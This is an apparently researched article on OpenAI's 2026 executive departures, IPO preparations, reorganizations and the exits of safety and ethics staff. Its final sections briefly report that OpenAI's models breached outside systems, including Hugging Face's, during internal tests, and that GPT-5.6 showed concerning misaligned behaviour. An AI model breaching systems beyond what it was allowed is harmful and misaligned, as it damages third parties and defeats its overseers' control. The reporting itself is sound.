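# The departures of Brad Lightcap, Denise Dresser and Chris Malone from OpenAI in August 2026

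## OpenAI's top posts, its valuation and its planned listing

On August 11, 2026, Brad Lightcap, who had run the daily business of the AI company OpenAI until April, announced that he was leaving after eight years. On August 13, news broke that Denise Dresser, who ran its sales, was also leaving, less than a year into the job (Hinchliffe 2026, *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*). By August 25, OpenAI had also confirmed that Chris Malone, its head of data centers, had left after 17 months (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing*).

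All three left while OpenAI was preparing for its listing, an initial public offering (IPO) in which it would sell shares to the public for the first time. Others had left earlier that year, and Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, described Lightcap's exit as the latest in a string of departures.

### The company and its top posts

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco and became widely known in late 2022, when it released the chatbot ChatGPT. Most people use ChatGPT for free. OpenAI's revenue comes from subscribers, companies that buy AI products for their staff (the enterprise business), software developers who pay to use its models in their own programs and, on a small scale so far, advertising. On March 31, 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and more than 50 million subscribers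 (OpenAI, 2026), so roughly one user in eighteen was paying. Revenue was $2 billion a month. The enterprise business accounted for more than 40 percent of it, and the company expected that share to match consumer sales by the end of the year. The head of enterprise sales was therefore responsible for a good part of the growth that OpenAI was promising its investors.

Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and Greg Brockman is its president. Both are co-founders. The title of president carries no fixed duties in an American company, but by late August 2026 Brockman was running OpenAI day to day under Altman, according to Parekh (2026), who summarized reporting by The Verge in *AI*.

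Sarah Friar is OpenAI's chief financial officer (CFO), the executive in charge of a company's accounts, budget and fundraising. Before an IPO, the CFO also has to prepare accounts that regulators and outside investors will accept. OpenAI hired Friar in June 2024, and Fortune (2024) asked that same week whether the choice of an experienced public-company executive meant that a listing was getting closer. Gizmodo's *‘Another Fundraise’* noted that she had been chief executive of Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, when it went public.

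A chief operating officer (COO) runs a company's daily business, which frees the chief executive for other work. A chief revenue officer (CRO) is responsible for sales and customer relations, and is usually held accountable when sales fall short of the forecast. Lightcap was OpenAI's chief financial officer from 2018 to 2022 and then COO until April 2026, when he moved to a role called special projects and continued to report to Altman. Dresser joined as CRO in December 2025. Malone, whose job had no such standard title, was in charge of data centers. These are part of what the industry calls compute, meaning the chips, buildings and electricity needed to train AI models and run them for customers.

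### How a private company goes public

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, or qualify for an exemption. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a staff guide for ordinary investors, describes most of the steps.

The company first writes a registration statement, typically on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks, its management and its accounts to potential investors. The company can first send the SEC a draft for nonpublic review, known as a confidential filing. Until 2017, only "emerging growth companies" had this option, a category now limited to companies with less than $1.235 billion in annual revenue. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) extended it to every company. OpenAI needed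 this change because its revenue, at $2 billion a month, was well above the limit.

SEC staff then read the draft for statements that conflict with the agency's rules or with accounting standards, and for passages that explain too little. They send the company comments, and it often revises the prospectus in response. The staff do not judge whether the shares are a good buy, and their review doesn't guarantee that the prospectus is complete or correct. Outsiders can't follow the review as it happens, and the SEC doesn't publish even the comment letters until at least 20 business days after it has cleared the sale.

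OpenAI must publish its registration statement, along with the drafts it submitted confidentially, at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which it presents itself to investors. *Making IPOs Great Again*, a May 2026 summary by the law firm Orrick of ideas for making IPOs easier, lists proposals to shorten or abolish this waiting period. For a company of OpenAI's size, the published prospectus must contain three years of audited accounts. It must also contain biographies of the directors and executive officers, because investors want to know who will run the business.

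During the road show, the underwriters, the investment banks that manage the sale, ask investors how many shares they would like and at what price. They record the answers in an order book and use it to recommend a price to the company, which makes the final decision. The banks' interests differ somewhat from the company's. A high price raises more money for the company and more in fees for the banks, but a somewhat low price makes it easier for the banks to find buyers and pleases the clients who get shares at the start. Once the company has dealt with the SEC staff's comments, the SEC declares the registration effective and the sale can go ahead. The shares then begin trading on a stock exchange, where the price may soon move well above or below the offering price.

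Founders, employees and early investors usually wait longer for their money. Many sign a lock-up agreement, a promise not to sell their shares, typically for 180 days after the IPO.

### Where OpenAI stood in August 2026

OpenAI's last big sale of shares before the departures was a private funding round that closed on March 31. It raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, the price of the whole company implied by what investors paid for their new shares. The figure is "post-money", meaning it includes the new cash, so the investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their investment and bought about a seventh of it.

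Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank put in $30 billion each, which together made up most of the round. OpenAI described the money as "committed capital", and some of it was conditional. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's share, more than a quarter of the whole round, depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone.

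OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June. It announced the filing on June 8 in a short notice, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), because it expected the news to leak. The company had not decided when to list. It wrote that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", but that the filing gave it the option to list sooner. The Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) counted OpenAI as the third of three large AI companies moving toward the stock market.

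Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reports that the company was also working toward a tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees of a private company can sell their shares for cash. This reduces the pressure to list, because staff no longer depend on an IPO to sell their shares.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*, Altman told employees on Slack that he expected an IPO "within the next year", but added that progress on self-improving AI might give OpenAI good reasons to stay private for a time.

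By August the press was discussing a listing at more than $1 trillion. Forlini used that figure without giving a source, so it is best taken as market talk. A listing at that level would have valued OpenAI at least 17 percent higher than investors did in March.

Friar was more definite about the date than anyone at the company had been. She told employees at an all-hands meeting on Wednesday, August 19 that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) gives the date of the meeting, which was eight days after Lightcap announced his exit. CNBC first reported the remarks, citing two unnamed people. Friar was speaking privately to staff, and the public knows her words only because somebody passed them on, so The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner* goes too far in describing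 the comment as putting the timing "on the record". Her remarks also allowed for a later listing than Altman's had. A listing in December 2027 would fit what she said, while his "within the next year" pointed to the middle of 2027 at the latest if he meant twelve months from the filing.

In the same meeting she played down the IPO, calling it "a milestone, another fundraise", and told staff that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. The Next Web took this to mean that OpenAI did not need the cash from a listing and could choose when to list. That is partly right, but OpenAI had less flexibility than the $122 billion suggests. On the terms reported in April, $35 billion of it would arrive only if OpenAI listed or reached its milestone.

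Friar also asked employees not to worry if Anthropic listed first. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is OpenAI's main rival. Like OpenAI, it had filed confidentially for an IPO, which could come as early as September.

Her slides showed the company's revenue run rate up 35 percent so far that quarter, and the enterprise run rate up 50 percent. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year. OpenAI's had recently passed $40 billion, CNBC reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI booked $6.7 billion in revenue from April to June, which is about $27 billion a year. Some of that gap is growth since the end of June. OpenAI told investors that its growth had picked up in the new quarter, after it launched new models in July. Outsiders could not check the rest, because all these numbers came from slides shown to staff or figures given to investors,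 and could not be compared with audited accounts until OpenAI published its prospectus.

In August 2026, OpenAI had taken the first step toward a listing, but the SEC had not finished its review. The company had not published a prospectus or begun a road show. Altman said in September that the company would not rush, Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. In early December, OpenAI still planned to list in 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*.

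### The crises of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI had lost leaders before. In November 2023 its board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest, most of the staff threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist, who had voted for the firing, left in May 2024. John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August. Murati resigned in September, and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, announced his exit the same day. A columnist for the Chinese technology site Leidi, 乐天 (2026), in *OpenAI人才流失潮在IPO前夕敲响“重大警钟”*, traces the later exits to the fight of 2023, and that fight to a quarrel over whether OpenAI had given up its public mission for profit. The link is plausible for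 Sutskever but weaker for Schulman, who said he wanted to concentrate on alignment research and hands-on technical work. The board's own complaint in 2023 was also about Altman's candor rather than the company's mission. It is doubtful that the old quarrel explains why Lightcap, Dresser and Malone left, since they worked on the business and the data centers, while the four who left in 2024 came from research and technology.

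## The reorganizations of 2025 and 2026 and the reported rivalries

The changes on the business side began on March 24, 2025, when Altman announced in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) that Lightcap would "oversee OpenAI's business and day-to-day operations". Lightcap was already COO, so the promotion consisted mostly of duties that Altman was handing over, which Fortune (2025) summed up as "CEO stuff". He was to lead what Altman called global deployment, meaning business strategy, key partnerships, infrastructure and operations. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO’s role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025) adds expansion abroad and the partnerships with companies such as Microsoft and Apple.

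Altman also promoted Mark Chen and Julia Villagra the same day. Chen got a larger role as chief research officer and was to tie research more closely to product development, while Villagra became chief people officer. Altman planned to focus on research and products.

### A CEO under the CEO

Six weeks later, Altman gave many of Lightcap's new responsibilities to Fidji Simo. In a message to staff on May 7, which OpenAI (2025) published the same day, he created the post of CEO of Applications for her. Simo was then chief executive of Instacart, the grocery delivery company, and had sat on OpenAI's board since March 2024. She had earlier run the Facebook app at Meta. Altman wrote that he had wanted to wait a few more weeks, but that a leak had forced him to announce the hire early.

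Altman stayed chief executive of the whole company, and Simo reported to him. Research, compute and the safety teams also continued to report to him directly. Simo took over the existing business and operational teams, which Altman called the company's "traditional" functions. A source told Bloomberg that she would also oversee finance and product development, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI appoints former Instacart, Meta executive Fidji Simo CEO of Applications* (2025). If so, Altman was giving up products too, six weeks after choosing to focus on them.

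The message did not mention Lightcap. He remained COO, but the work he had been given in March was now in the part of the company that Simo would run. She started on August 18, so he was the most senior business executive after Altman for less than five months.

Simo's part of the company was large from the start and seems to have grown. *Instacart’s former CEO is taking the reins of a big chunk* (Field, 2025) put it at a third of the company or more. *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) put it at more than half of the workforce, and a month later Hinchliffe wrote that two-thirds of the organization had reported up to Simo. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to The Information's organization chart (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026, *OpenAI*), so two-thirds would be about 3,000 people.

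One of them was Friar, the CFO, who reported to Simo instead of Altman from August 2025. The arrangement drew little attention until spring 2026.

### Three people on enterprise sales

OpenAI announced on December 9, 2025 that it had hired Dresser as CRO. She had been chief executive of Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, and before that had spent more than a decade in sales at Salesforce. OpenAI put her in charge of worldwide revenue strategy for enterprise sales and for "customer success", which means helping customers use what they have bought (OpenAI, 2025). The company had more than a million business customers at the time.

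Barret Zoph returned to OpenAI in mid-January 2026. He had joined in 2022 and left in late 2024 for Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor he founded with Murati. Shortly after his return, OpenAI said he would lead its push into the enterprise business, according to The Verge's *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*.

In early 2026, Lightcap as COO, Dresser as CRO and Zoph as head of enterprise sales all had some responsibility for selling to companies. Some overlap is normal in a company that grows this fast, but by mid-August all three had left or announced that they were leaving.

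### The memo of April 3, 2026

Simo was CEO of Applications from her start in August 2025 until shortly before April 3, 2026, when The Verge's *OpenAI’s AGI boss is taking a leave of absence* noted that she had held that title "until recently". She was then CEO of AGI Deployment until July 9. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that can match or surpass people at most tasks. The new title reflected a shift at OpenAI, whose executives were concentrating on AGI and robotics and wanted to put more of the company's capabilities into a single "super app", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). Some journalists kept using the old title, including Forlini in August.

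On April 3, Simo told employees in a memo that she was taking medical leave and set out who would do what while she was away. The Information reported the memo first. Reporters at Axios, The Verge and Bloomberg then saw it, so the account of its contents is better supported than most press reports about OpenAI's leadership.

Simo had relapsed with postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a disorder of the autonomic nervous system that causes lightheadedness, fainting and a racing heart. She had spoken publicly about the illness since before she joined OpenAI. She wrote that she had put off medical tests and new therapies the whole time she worked there to avoid missing a day of work. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) quotes her as writing, "I've pushed a little too far". She expected to be away for several weeks.

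In her absence, Brockman took over products, including the super app, which was to combine ChatGPT, a coding tool and a web browser. Friar, Dresser and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, jointly took over business and operations.

Lightcap stepped down as COO and moved to special projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) describes one of his main tasks as a joint venture with private equity firms. The venture would sell OpenAI's software to companies. Such a deal appeals to an AI developer because each private equity firm owns many businesses that could become customers. Business Chief's *Why is OpenAI Reshuffling its C-suite?* names TPG, Brookfield Asset Management and Bain Capital as partners and calls the venture "US$10bn-funded". That looks like a misreading, since Axios gives $10 billion as the venture's reported pre-money valuation,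 meaning its value before investors add cash.

Was this a demotion? Simo's memo presented it as a better use of Lightcap's talents. She called him "our go-to for complex deals and investments across the company" and wrote that he could now give all his energy to them. The Verge, which had seen the memo, wrote that he had "decided to step down" as COO. Four months later, Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* had it the other way round, writing that OpenAI "moved Lightcap out of the COO role". Neither wording comes with a named source who could settle the matter. In terms of duties, he clearly lost a lot. He went from running the company's daily business to working on particular deals, even if he now reported directly to Altman. (Forlini writes that he "still" reported to Altman, which would mean that this part of his job had not changed.)

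Dresser gained the most on the business side, taking on most of Lightcap's responsibilities while remaining CRO. She reported to Simo, who was away. Kwon's strategy team took over both Lightcap's work with governments and OpenAI for Countries, the company's program for helping countries build up their own AI. OpenAI did not name a new COO.

The memo also covered Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, who was stepping down to focus on her recovery from cancer. Gary Briggs, who had held the same job at Meta and had stood in for Rouch during an earlier leave, took over temporarily and reported to Kwon. Rouch would help look for a permanent successor and hoped to return later in a narrower role if her health allowed.

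In reply to questions about these events, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told The Verge that the company had "a strong leadership team focused on our biggest priorities" and was in a good position to continue "with continuity and momentum". The second phrase is hard to reconcile with the memo, which changed who ran products, sales, operations and marketing in one day. OpenAI had also been without its chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, since January.

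### The exits of April and June

Three more executives announced in April that they were leaving. Kevin Weil was the vice president in charge of OpenAI for Science and had earlier been head of product at Instagram. Bill Peebles led Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Srinivas Narayanan was chief technology officer for business applications.

In March, Simo had told staff that the company must not be "distracted by side quests" and had to get productivity right, especially for businesses. OpenAI then dropped Sora, Peebles's product, partly to free up compute for its enterprise and coding tools. Peebles announced his exit afterward, and losing Sora may have contributed to it. That explanation fits Narayanan poorly, since he was in charge of the technology behind the products that OpenAI had decided to concentrate on.

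Zoph left in June, five months after his return. OpenAI confirmed his exit to The Verge. His departure from enterprise sales was awkward because OpenAI was counting most on that business and coding tools before its listing. It also added to Dresser's workload. Axios reported that she was already covering for both Lightcap and Simo.

Brockman's temporary job became permanent on May 15, when OpenAI announced another reorganization that made him the official lead for all products, The Verge's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* (2026) reports. In a memo, he explained that the company was betting its product strategy for the year on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It would therefore merge ChatGPT with Codex, its coding tool, and invest in "a single agentic platform". Simo was still on leave when OpenAI put Brockman in charge of products,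 which had been a central part of her job.

### Simo's resignation and Brockman's new duties

On July 9, nearly fourteen weeks after the memo, Simo announced that she would not return to her full-time role. She wrote on X that her leave had followed "a severe exacerbation of a chronic illness", and that recovery would be much longer and more complex than she had expected. She became a part-time adviser. OpenAI unveiled the super app the same day.

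Altman replied that he was "really sad about this" and grateful for what she had done. Simo also recalled that Mark Zuckerberg had urged her to take a year off when her health first declined at Facebook. "I wish I had listened", she said. Her stated reason for leaving is consistent with everything she had said about her illness over the years, and there is no good reason to look for another.

Citing an internal memo, Bloomberg reported that Brockman, Friar and Kwon would divide Fidji Simo's duties. Reuters could not immediately verify this, but later coverage agrees. Brockman and Kwon took on much of her role, while Friar, busy preparing the listing, took on less. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) describes Brockman's share as the ChatGPT product business.

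Forlini (2026) reports in *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?* that Brockman also took over the revenue organization in early July, after Simo's exit. Dresser ran this group of roughly 1,200 people, so she then answered to Brockman. Current and former employees of the group told Forlini that it had changed constantly for years and that keeping up was exhausting.

Brockman's position had changed quickly. At the end of March, Palazzolo and colleagues had singled him out as influential though not at the top of the organization chart, because he reported to Altman and spent most of his time writing code. At a press roundtable in July, he described his earlier work in somewhat grander terms, telling reporters that in 2025 he had been "very focused" on compute and on building the models. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* quotes an unnamed source who called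 him "a founder in founder mode" and said he was meeting more customers and teams than ever before.

By August his responsibilities included ChatGPT and the other consumer products, Codex, the enterprise business, advertising, growth, data science and the large infrastructure build-out. They did not include research, according to Hayden Field, who covers the company for The Verge and described his role in the publication's podcast interview *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. Altman, who had kept responsibility for compute in 2025, now concentrated on the company's long-term direction and the listing.

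Field did not think Brockman had planned this. Lightcap's commercial work went to Dresser in April, and part of it passed to Brockman when she left. But he also made appointments himself. A source familiar with the decision told Forlini that Brockman chose to hire Dali Rajic, Dresser's successor.

Field traces Altman's willingness to let Brockman collect so much power to the crisis of November 2023, when people Altman had trusted voted against him and Brockman gave up his job for him. She added that Altman has never been much interested in the details of daily operations, while Brockman is, and colleagues regard him as an engineer who gets things done. This is a reporter's interpretation, but it fits Altman's pattern of delegating daily operations, which he first handed to Lightcap in March 2025 and later to others.

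Brockman's political giving became harder to treat as a private matter once he ran most of the company. He had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump, and Altman had stressed that the gift was personal. Field expected the donation to help OpenAI in Washington but hurt Brockman's standing with employees, some of whom might leave over it.

Brockman defended the turnover on CNBC in August. He called OpenAI "a very resilient organization" that had gone through different eras with different sets of leaders. "I'm constant, Sam is a constant", he said. Field thought Brockman had to say this. The two founders have outlasted everybody else, but that is little help to a customer whose contact has changed again or an employee with another new manager.

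### The reported rivalries

The best-documented dispute among OpenAI's leaders in 2026 was between Altman and Friar, over when to take the company public and how much to spend on compute. The Information reported it on April 5, two days after Simo's memo.

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans*, which summarizes the article, Altman wanted an IPO as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, although OpenAI would spend more than $200 billion before it began to generate cash. Friar had suggested internally that OpenAI might not be ready that year, and she worried about the financial risk of its spending on compute. Both claims about Friar come from a single unnamed source who had spoken with her.

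Other unnamed sources told The Information that Altman had left Friar out of conversations with investors and out of meetings on important financial decisions. *Things are getting weird on OpenAI's leadership team* (Nusca, 2026) quotes the article on one of these meetings, where "her absence was notable and awkward" because she had taken part in an earlier conversation on the same subject. Nusca also asks whether it is strange for a CFO to report to anyone but the chief executive. It is unusual for a company preparing to go public. Once OpenAI is public, the chief executive and the CFO will both have to certify its accounts, and investors will expect them to work closely together.

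Altman and Friar responded in a joint statement that they were "fully aligned" that lasting access to compute was central to OpenAI's strategy, and that they had "both been directly involved in every consequential compute decision" for more than a year. The statement clearly denies a rift over compute, although two people can take part in the same decisions and still disagree about them. The passages PYMNTS quotes don't mention the date of the listing or the conversations with investors.

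OpenAI's finances left plenty to disagree about. The Wall Street Journal reported on the same day that OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on computing power for research in 2028, and to burn through $85 billion that year even if it nearly doubled its sales. Counting the cost of training new models, it would not break even until the 2030s. A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI put growth ahead of profits and could cut its spending on training, but expected a good return on that spending.

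According to index.vn's summary of later Journal reporting, also from April, unnamed sources said that OpenAI's directors had been examining the company's data center deals and had questioned Altman's push for more computing power while business was slowing. OpenAI had missed its internal goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. Friar and other executives were trying to control spending and impose more discipline. If this is right, Friar was less isolated than the first article made her seem, and the argument was at least as much about Altman's spending as about his relationship with her.

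By the autumn, Altman was in no rush to list OpenAI and the company was planning to do so in 2027, which was consistent with Friar's reported doubts about an earlier listing. This does not prove that the two had quarreled, since Altman could have changed his mind for other reasons, but it does show that the doubts attributed to her were reasonable. She kept her job and received additional duties in both April and July, so the one executive the press described as at odds with Altman is among those who stayed.

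The evidence of friction between Altman and Brockman is much older. Emails and journal entries made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that in the company's early years, Brockman and Sutskever sometimes questioned how badly Altman wanted to be chief executive and how this related to his political ambitions. In Field's retelling, they also worried about a "dictatorship" over AGI. As documents rather than anonymous claims, these are stronger evidence than most, but they are about a decade old, and Brockman has since sided with Altman at important moments. Field speculated that Brockman could become chief executive one day, with Altman as chairman, but she doubted that Altman would give up the title easily.

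She also described a more ordinary conflict over who gets to use the company's limited compute. Researchers complain they get too little, while the product teams say they need all of it. She named no individuals on either side. Brockman now runs both the products and the infrastructure, so he will have to refuse some of these requests himself.

### Who held the main posts in 2026

The table gives the position at three points in the year. The January and May columns describe the end of each month. By then, Zoph had returned in January and Brockman had become the official head of products in May.

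| Post | January 2026 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sam Altman | Sam Altman | Sam Altman |
| President | Greg Brockman | Greg Brockman, also head of all products | Greg Brockman, also in charge of products, sales and infrastructure |
| CEO of Applications, later CEO of AGI Deployment | Fidji Simo | Fidji Simo, on medical leave | No holder; Simo a part-time adviser |
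| Chief operating officer | Brad Lightcap | No holder; Denise Dresser did most of the work | No holder; Brockman ran daily operations |
| Special projects | Role did not yet exist | Brad Lightcap | Lightcap had announced his exit |
| Chief financial officer | Sarah Friar | Sarah Friar | Sarah Friar |
| Chief revenue officer | Denise Dresser | Denise Dresser | Dali Rajic |
| Chief strategy officer | Jason Kwon | Jason Kwon, also in charge of government work | Jason Kwon, with some of Simo's former duties |
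| Head of enterprise sales | Barret Zoph | Barret Zoph | Zoph had left in June |
| Head of data centers | Chris Malone | Chris Malone | Malone had left by late August |

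## The safety departures of July and the exit of ethics head Chloé Bakalar

OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in July 2026 without a public announcement. The Financial Times broke the news in *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* on August 10, a day before Lightcap announced his own exit. By then, three senior safety staff had also left or told colleagues they would.

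### Bakalar's post

Bakalar joined OpenAI in August 2025 as AI ethics lead. She had spent six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist and built her programs' principles into products such as Instagram and Facebook. She had also held academic posts at University College London, Temple University and Princeton.

At OpenAI, Bakalar worked mainly on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI and the debate over machine consciousness, according to one person familiar with her role. The same person told the Financial Times that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement.

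That claim comes from a single unnamed source, but OpenAI's reply did not contradict it. "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI", a spokesperson said, adding that several research teams dealt with ethical questions while building the models. The spokesperson did not mention a search for a successor, so OpenAI probably did not mean to fill the post, though it never said so.

Bakalar had made a similar point. She told an audience at an AI conference that ethics was "everyone's responsibility" and that no AI developer should have just one person as its "moral centre". But her job at the time was to lead that work. She wanted her colleagues to stop leaving ethics to people like her, not for the company to have nobody in charge of it.

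Nobody has given a reason for Bakalar's exit, and it isn't clear whether she resigned or OpenAI ended her job. The company thanked her for her contributions, and she declined to comment. She stayed about eleven months, but Dresser and Zoph stayed for less time, so her short tenure alone is weak evidence of a dispute over ethics.

### Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, led teams that work on making its models safe to release. He told staff in the second week of July that he was leaving, as Zeff first reported in WIRED. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over the post in 2024, when Lilian Weng left it to co-found Thinking Machines Lab. He left at the end of July, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

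Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, told colleagues earlier the same week that he would leave after nine years of safety research. Gizmodo dates his resignation to about four days before the news about Heidecke. Achiam had been chief futurist for only about five months. Until early 2026 he led the mission alignment team, which OpenAI set up in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

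His exit resembles Lightcap's in this respect. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI内部动荡加剧* (2026), a Chinese summary of a later Financial Times article, notes that Lightcap, Kevin Weil and Achiam all moved into new or vaguely defined posts before they left. Three cases are not many, and such a post can suit somebody who already wants to leave. Still, Achiam led a team before his move and held only a title after it, so he lost duties, as Lightcap had.

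The least is known about Sandhini Agarwal. Axios reports that she left in July and had previously led safety teams. In spring 2025 she ran the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews the risks of new models and advises OpenAI's leaders on safeguards. A spokesperson told the publication Obsolete at the time that she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions on which safeguards a model needed. If she still had that job in July 2026, OpenAI lost the person who made those decisions and its head of safety systems in the same month. But Axios's use of "previously" suggests that she had given up at least some of her duties by then.

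Axios also wrongly reported that the heads of ethics and safety and the chief futurist had left in the same week as Lightcap and Dresser. Heidecke and Achiam had given notice about a month earlier, in early July, and Bakalar had left before August began. The error makes the departures look more like a single walkout than they were.

### Safety moves under research

Heidecke's exit followed a reorganization that brought the safety and research teams closer together. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the reorganization in a memo that Zeff saw. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

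Glaese, the head of safety systems, reports to Chen, according to aidatumpoint. There are now at least two executives between her and Altman. In May 2025, the safety teams still reported directly to him.

Chen justified the change by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told WIRED that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct say in decisions about models, products and launches. A spokesperson also explained the change to Business Insider, saying that safety decisions require knowing what a model can do and research decisions require knowing the possible harm, according to *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (IT之家, 2026).

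This argument is reasonable, because safety staff who work alongside researchers can influence how they train a model, while those who first see it when it is nearly finished can do little except delay it. But the same executives are now responsible for both building the models and judging whether they are safe. When a safety test conflicts with a deadline, the safety staff have to persuade a boss who also wants the model finished. Such conflicts were possible that week, as OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6, its best model yet at agentic coding, and had said that it showed concerning kinds of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models.

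The reorganization may have contributed to Heidecke's decision, since it put his post under Glaese. Neither he nor OpenAI has said that it did.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

At the end of July, OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams, the Financial Times reported on August 15, citing several unnamed people. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause severe or catastrophic harm, for example by helping somebody make a biological weapon, and had worked on ways to prevent it.

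OpenAI denied this three days later. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", a spokesperson said in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

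The two accounts are closer than they sound. Both have different people in charge of different risks, and they disagree about whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's version does weaken one criticism in the original article, that no single team had the whole picture any more, because Jain would have it. (The spokesperson called her "our head of safety", without the "interim" of July.)

The Preparedness team lost its leader, Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run it. He stayed at the company but moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The Next Web found no sign that anyone on the team had lost their job.

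Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman defending the restructuring. He said that OpenAI's technical progress called for "more robust" safeguards and that the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Chen had made the same argument in July.

Reports also differ on what the company meant by "streamlining" before the listing. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, applies the word to the team. 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), another Chinese summary of the Financial Times article, applies it to the executive departures. On the second reading, OpenAI was explaining why executives had left, and did not say that its work on catastrophic risks should be trimmed before an IPO.

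OpenAI's history makes people quick to believe the less favorable version of events. The company had already dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control a future AI smarter than humans, and its AGI readiness and mission alignment teams. Wallstreetcn reports that the exits of Bakalar, Achiam and Heidecke had added to unease inside the company, where one unnamed person called the situation somewhat worrying and spoke of an urgent need to get safety right.

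### The order of events

That same summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached outside systems during internal tests, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Reports differ on the date of the disclosure, which matters to any attempt to connect it with the exits. Calcalist places it days before the change to the Preparedness team, which would mean late July. The Next Web writes that OpenAI disclosed the incident at Black Hat, a security conference held in early August. Calcalist's article wrongly calls Dresser the CFO, so its date may also be wrong, but OpenAI may instead have confirmed the incident first and given details at the conference.

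| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around July 7 | Achiam tells colleagues that he is leaving |
| By July 11 | Heidecke tells staff that he is leaving; the safety teams move under Glaese |
| July, exact days unknown | Bakalar and Agarwal leave |
| End of July | OpenAI divides up the Preparedness team's work |
| Late July or early August | OpenAI discloses the incident |
| August 7 | OpenAI says it will slow development of its next model, Astra, to strengthen internal security |
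| August 10 | The Financial Times reports Bakalar's exit |
| August 15 | The Financial Times reports the end of the Preparedness team |
| August 18 | OpenAI denies having disbanded the team |

No report quotes any of the four leavers linking their exit to the incident. Heidecke gave notice a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed the incident, according to Fortune (2026), and Achiam slightly earlier, so neither was reacting to the public criticism. Both, especially Heidecke, could have known about the incident before the public did, but there is no evidence that it played a part in either decision.

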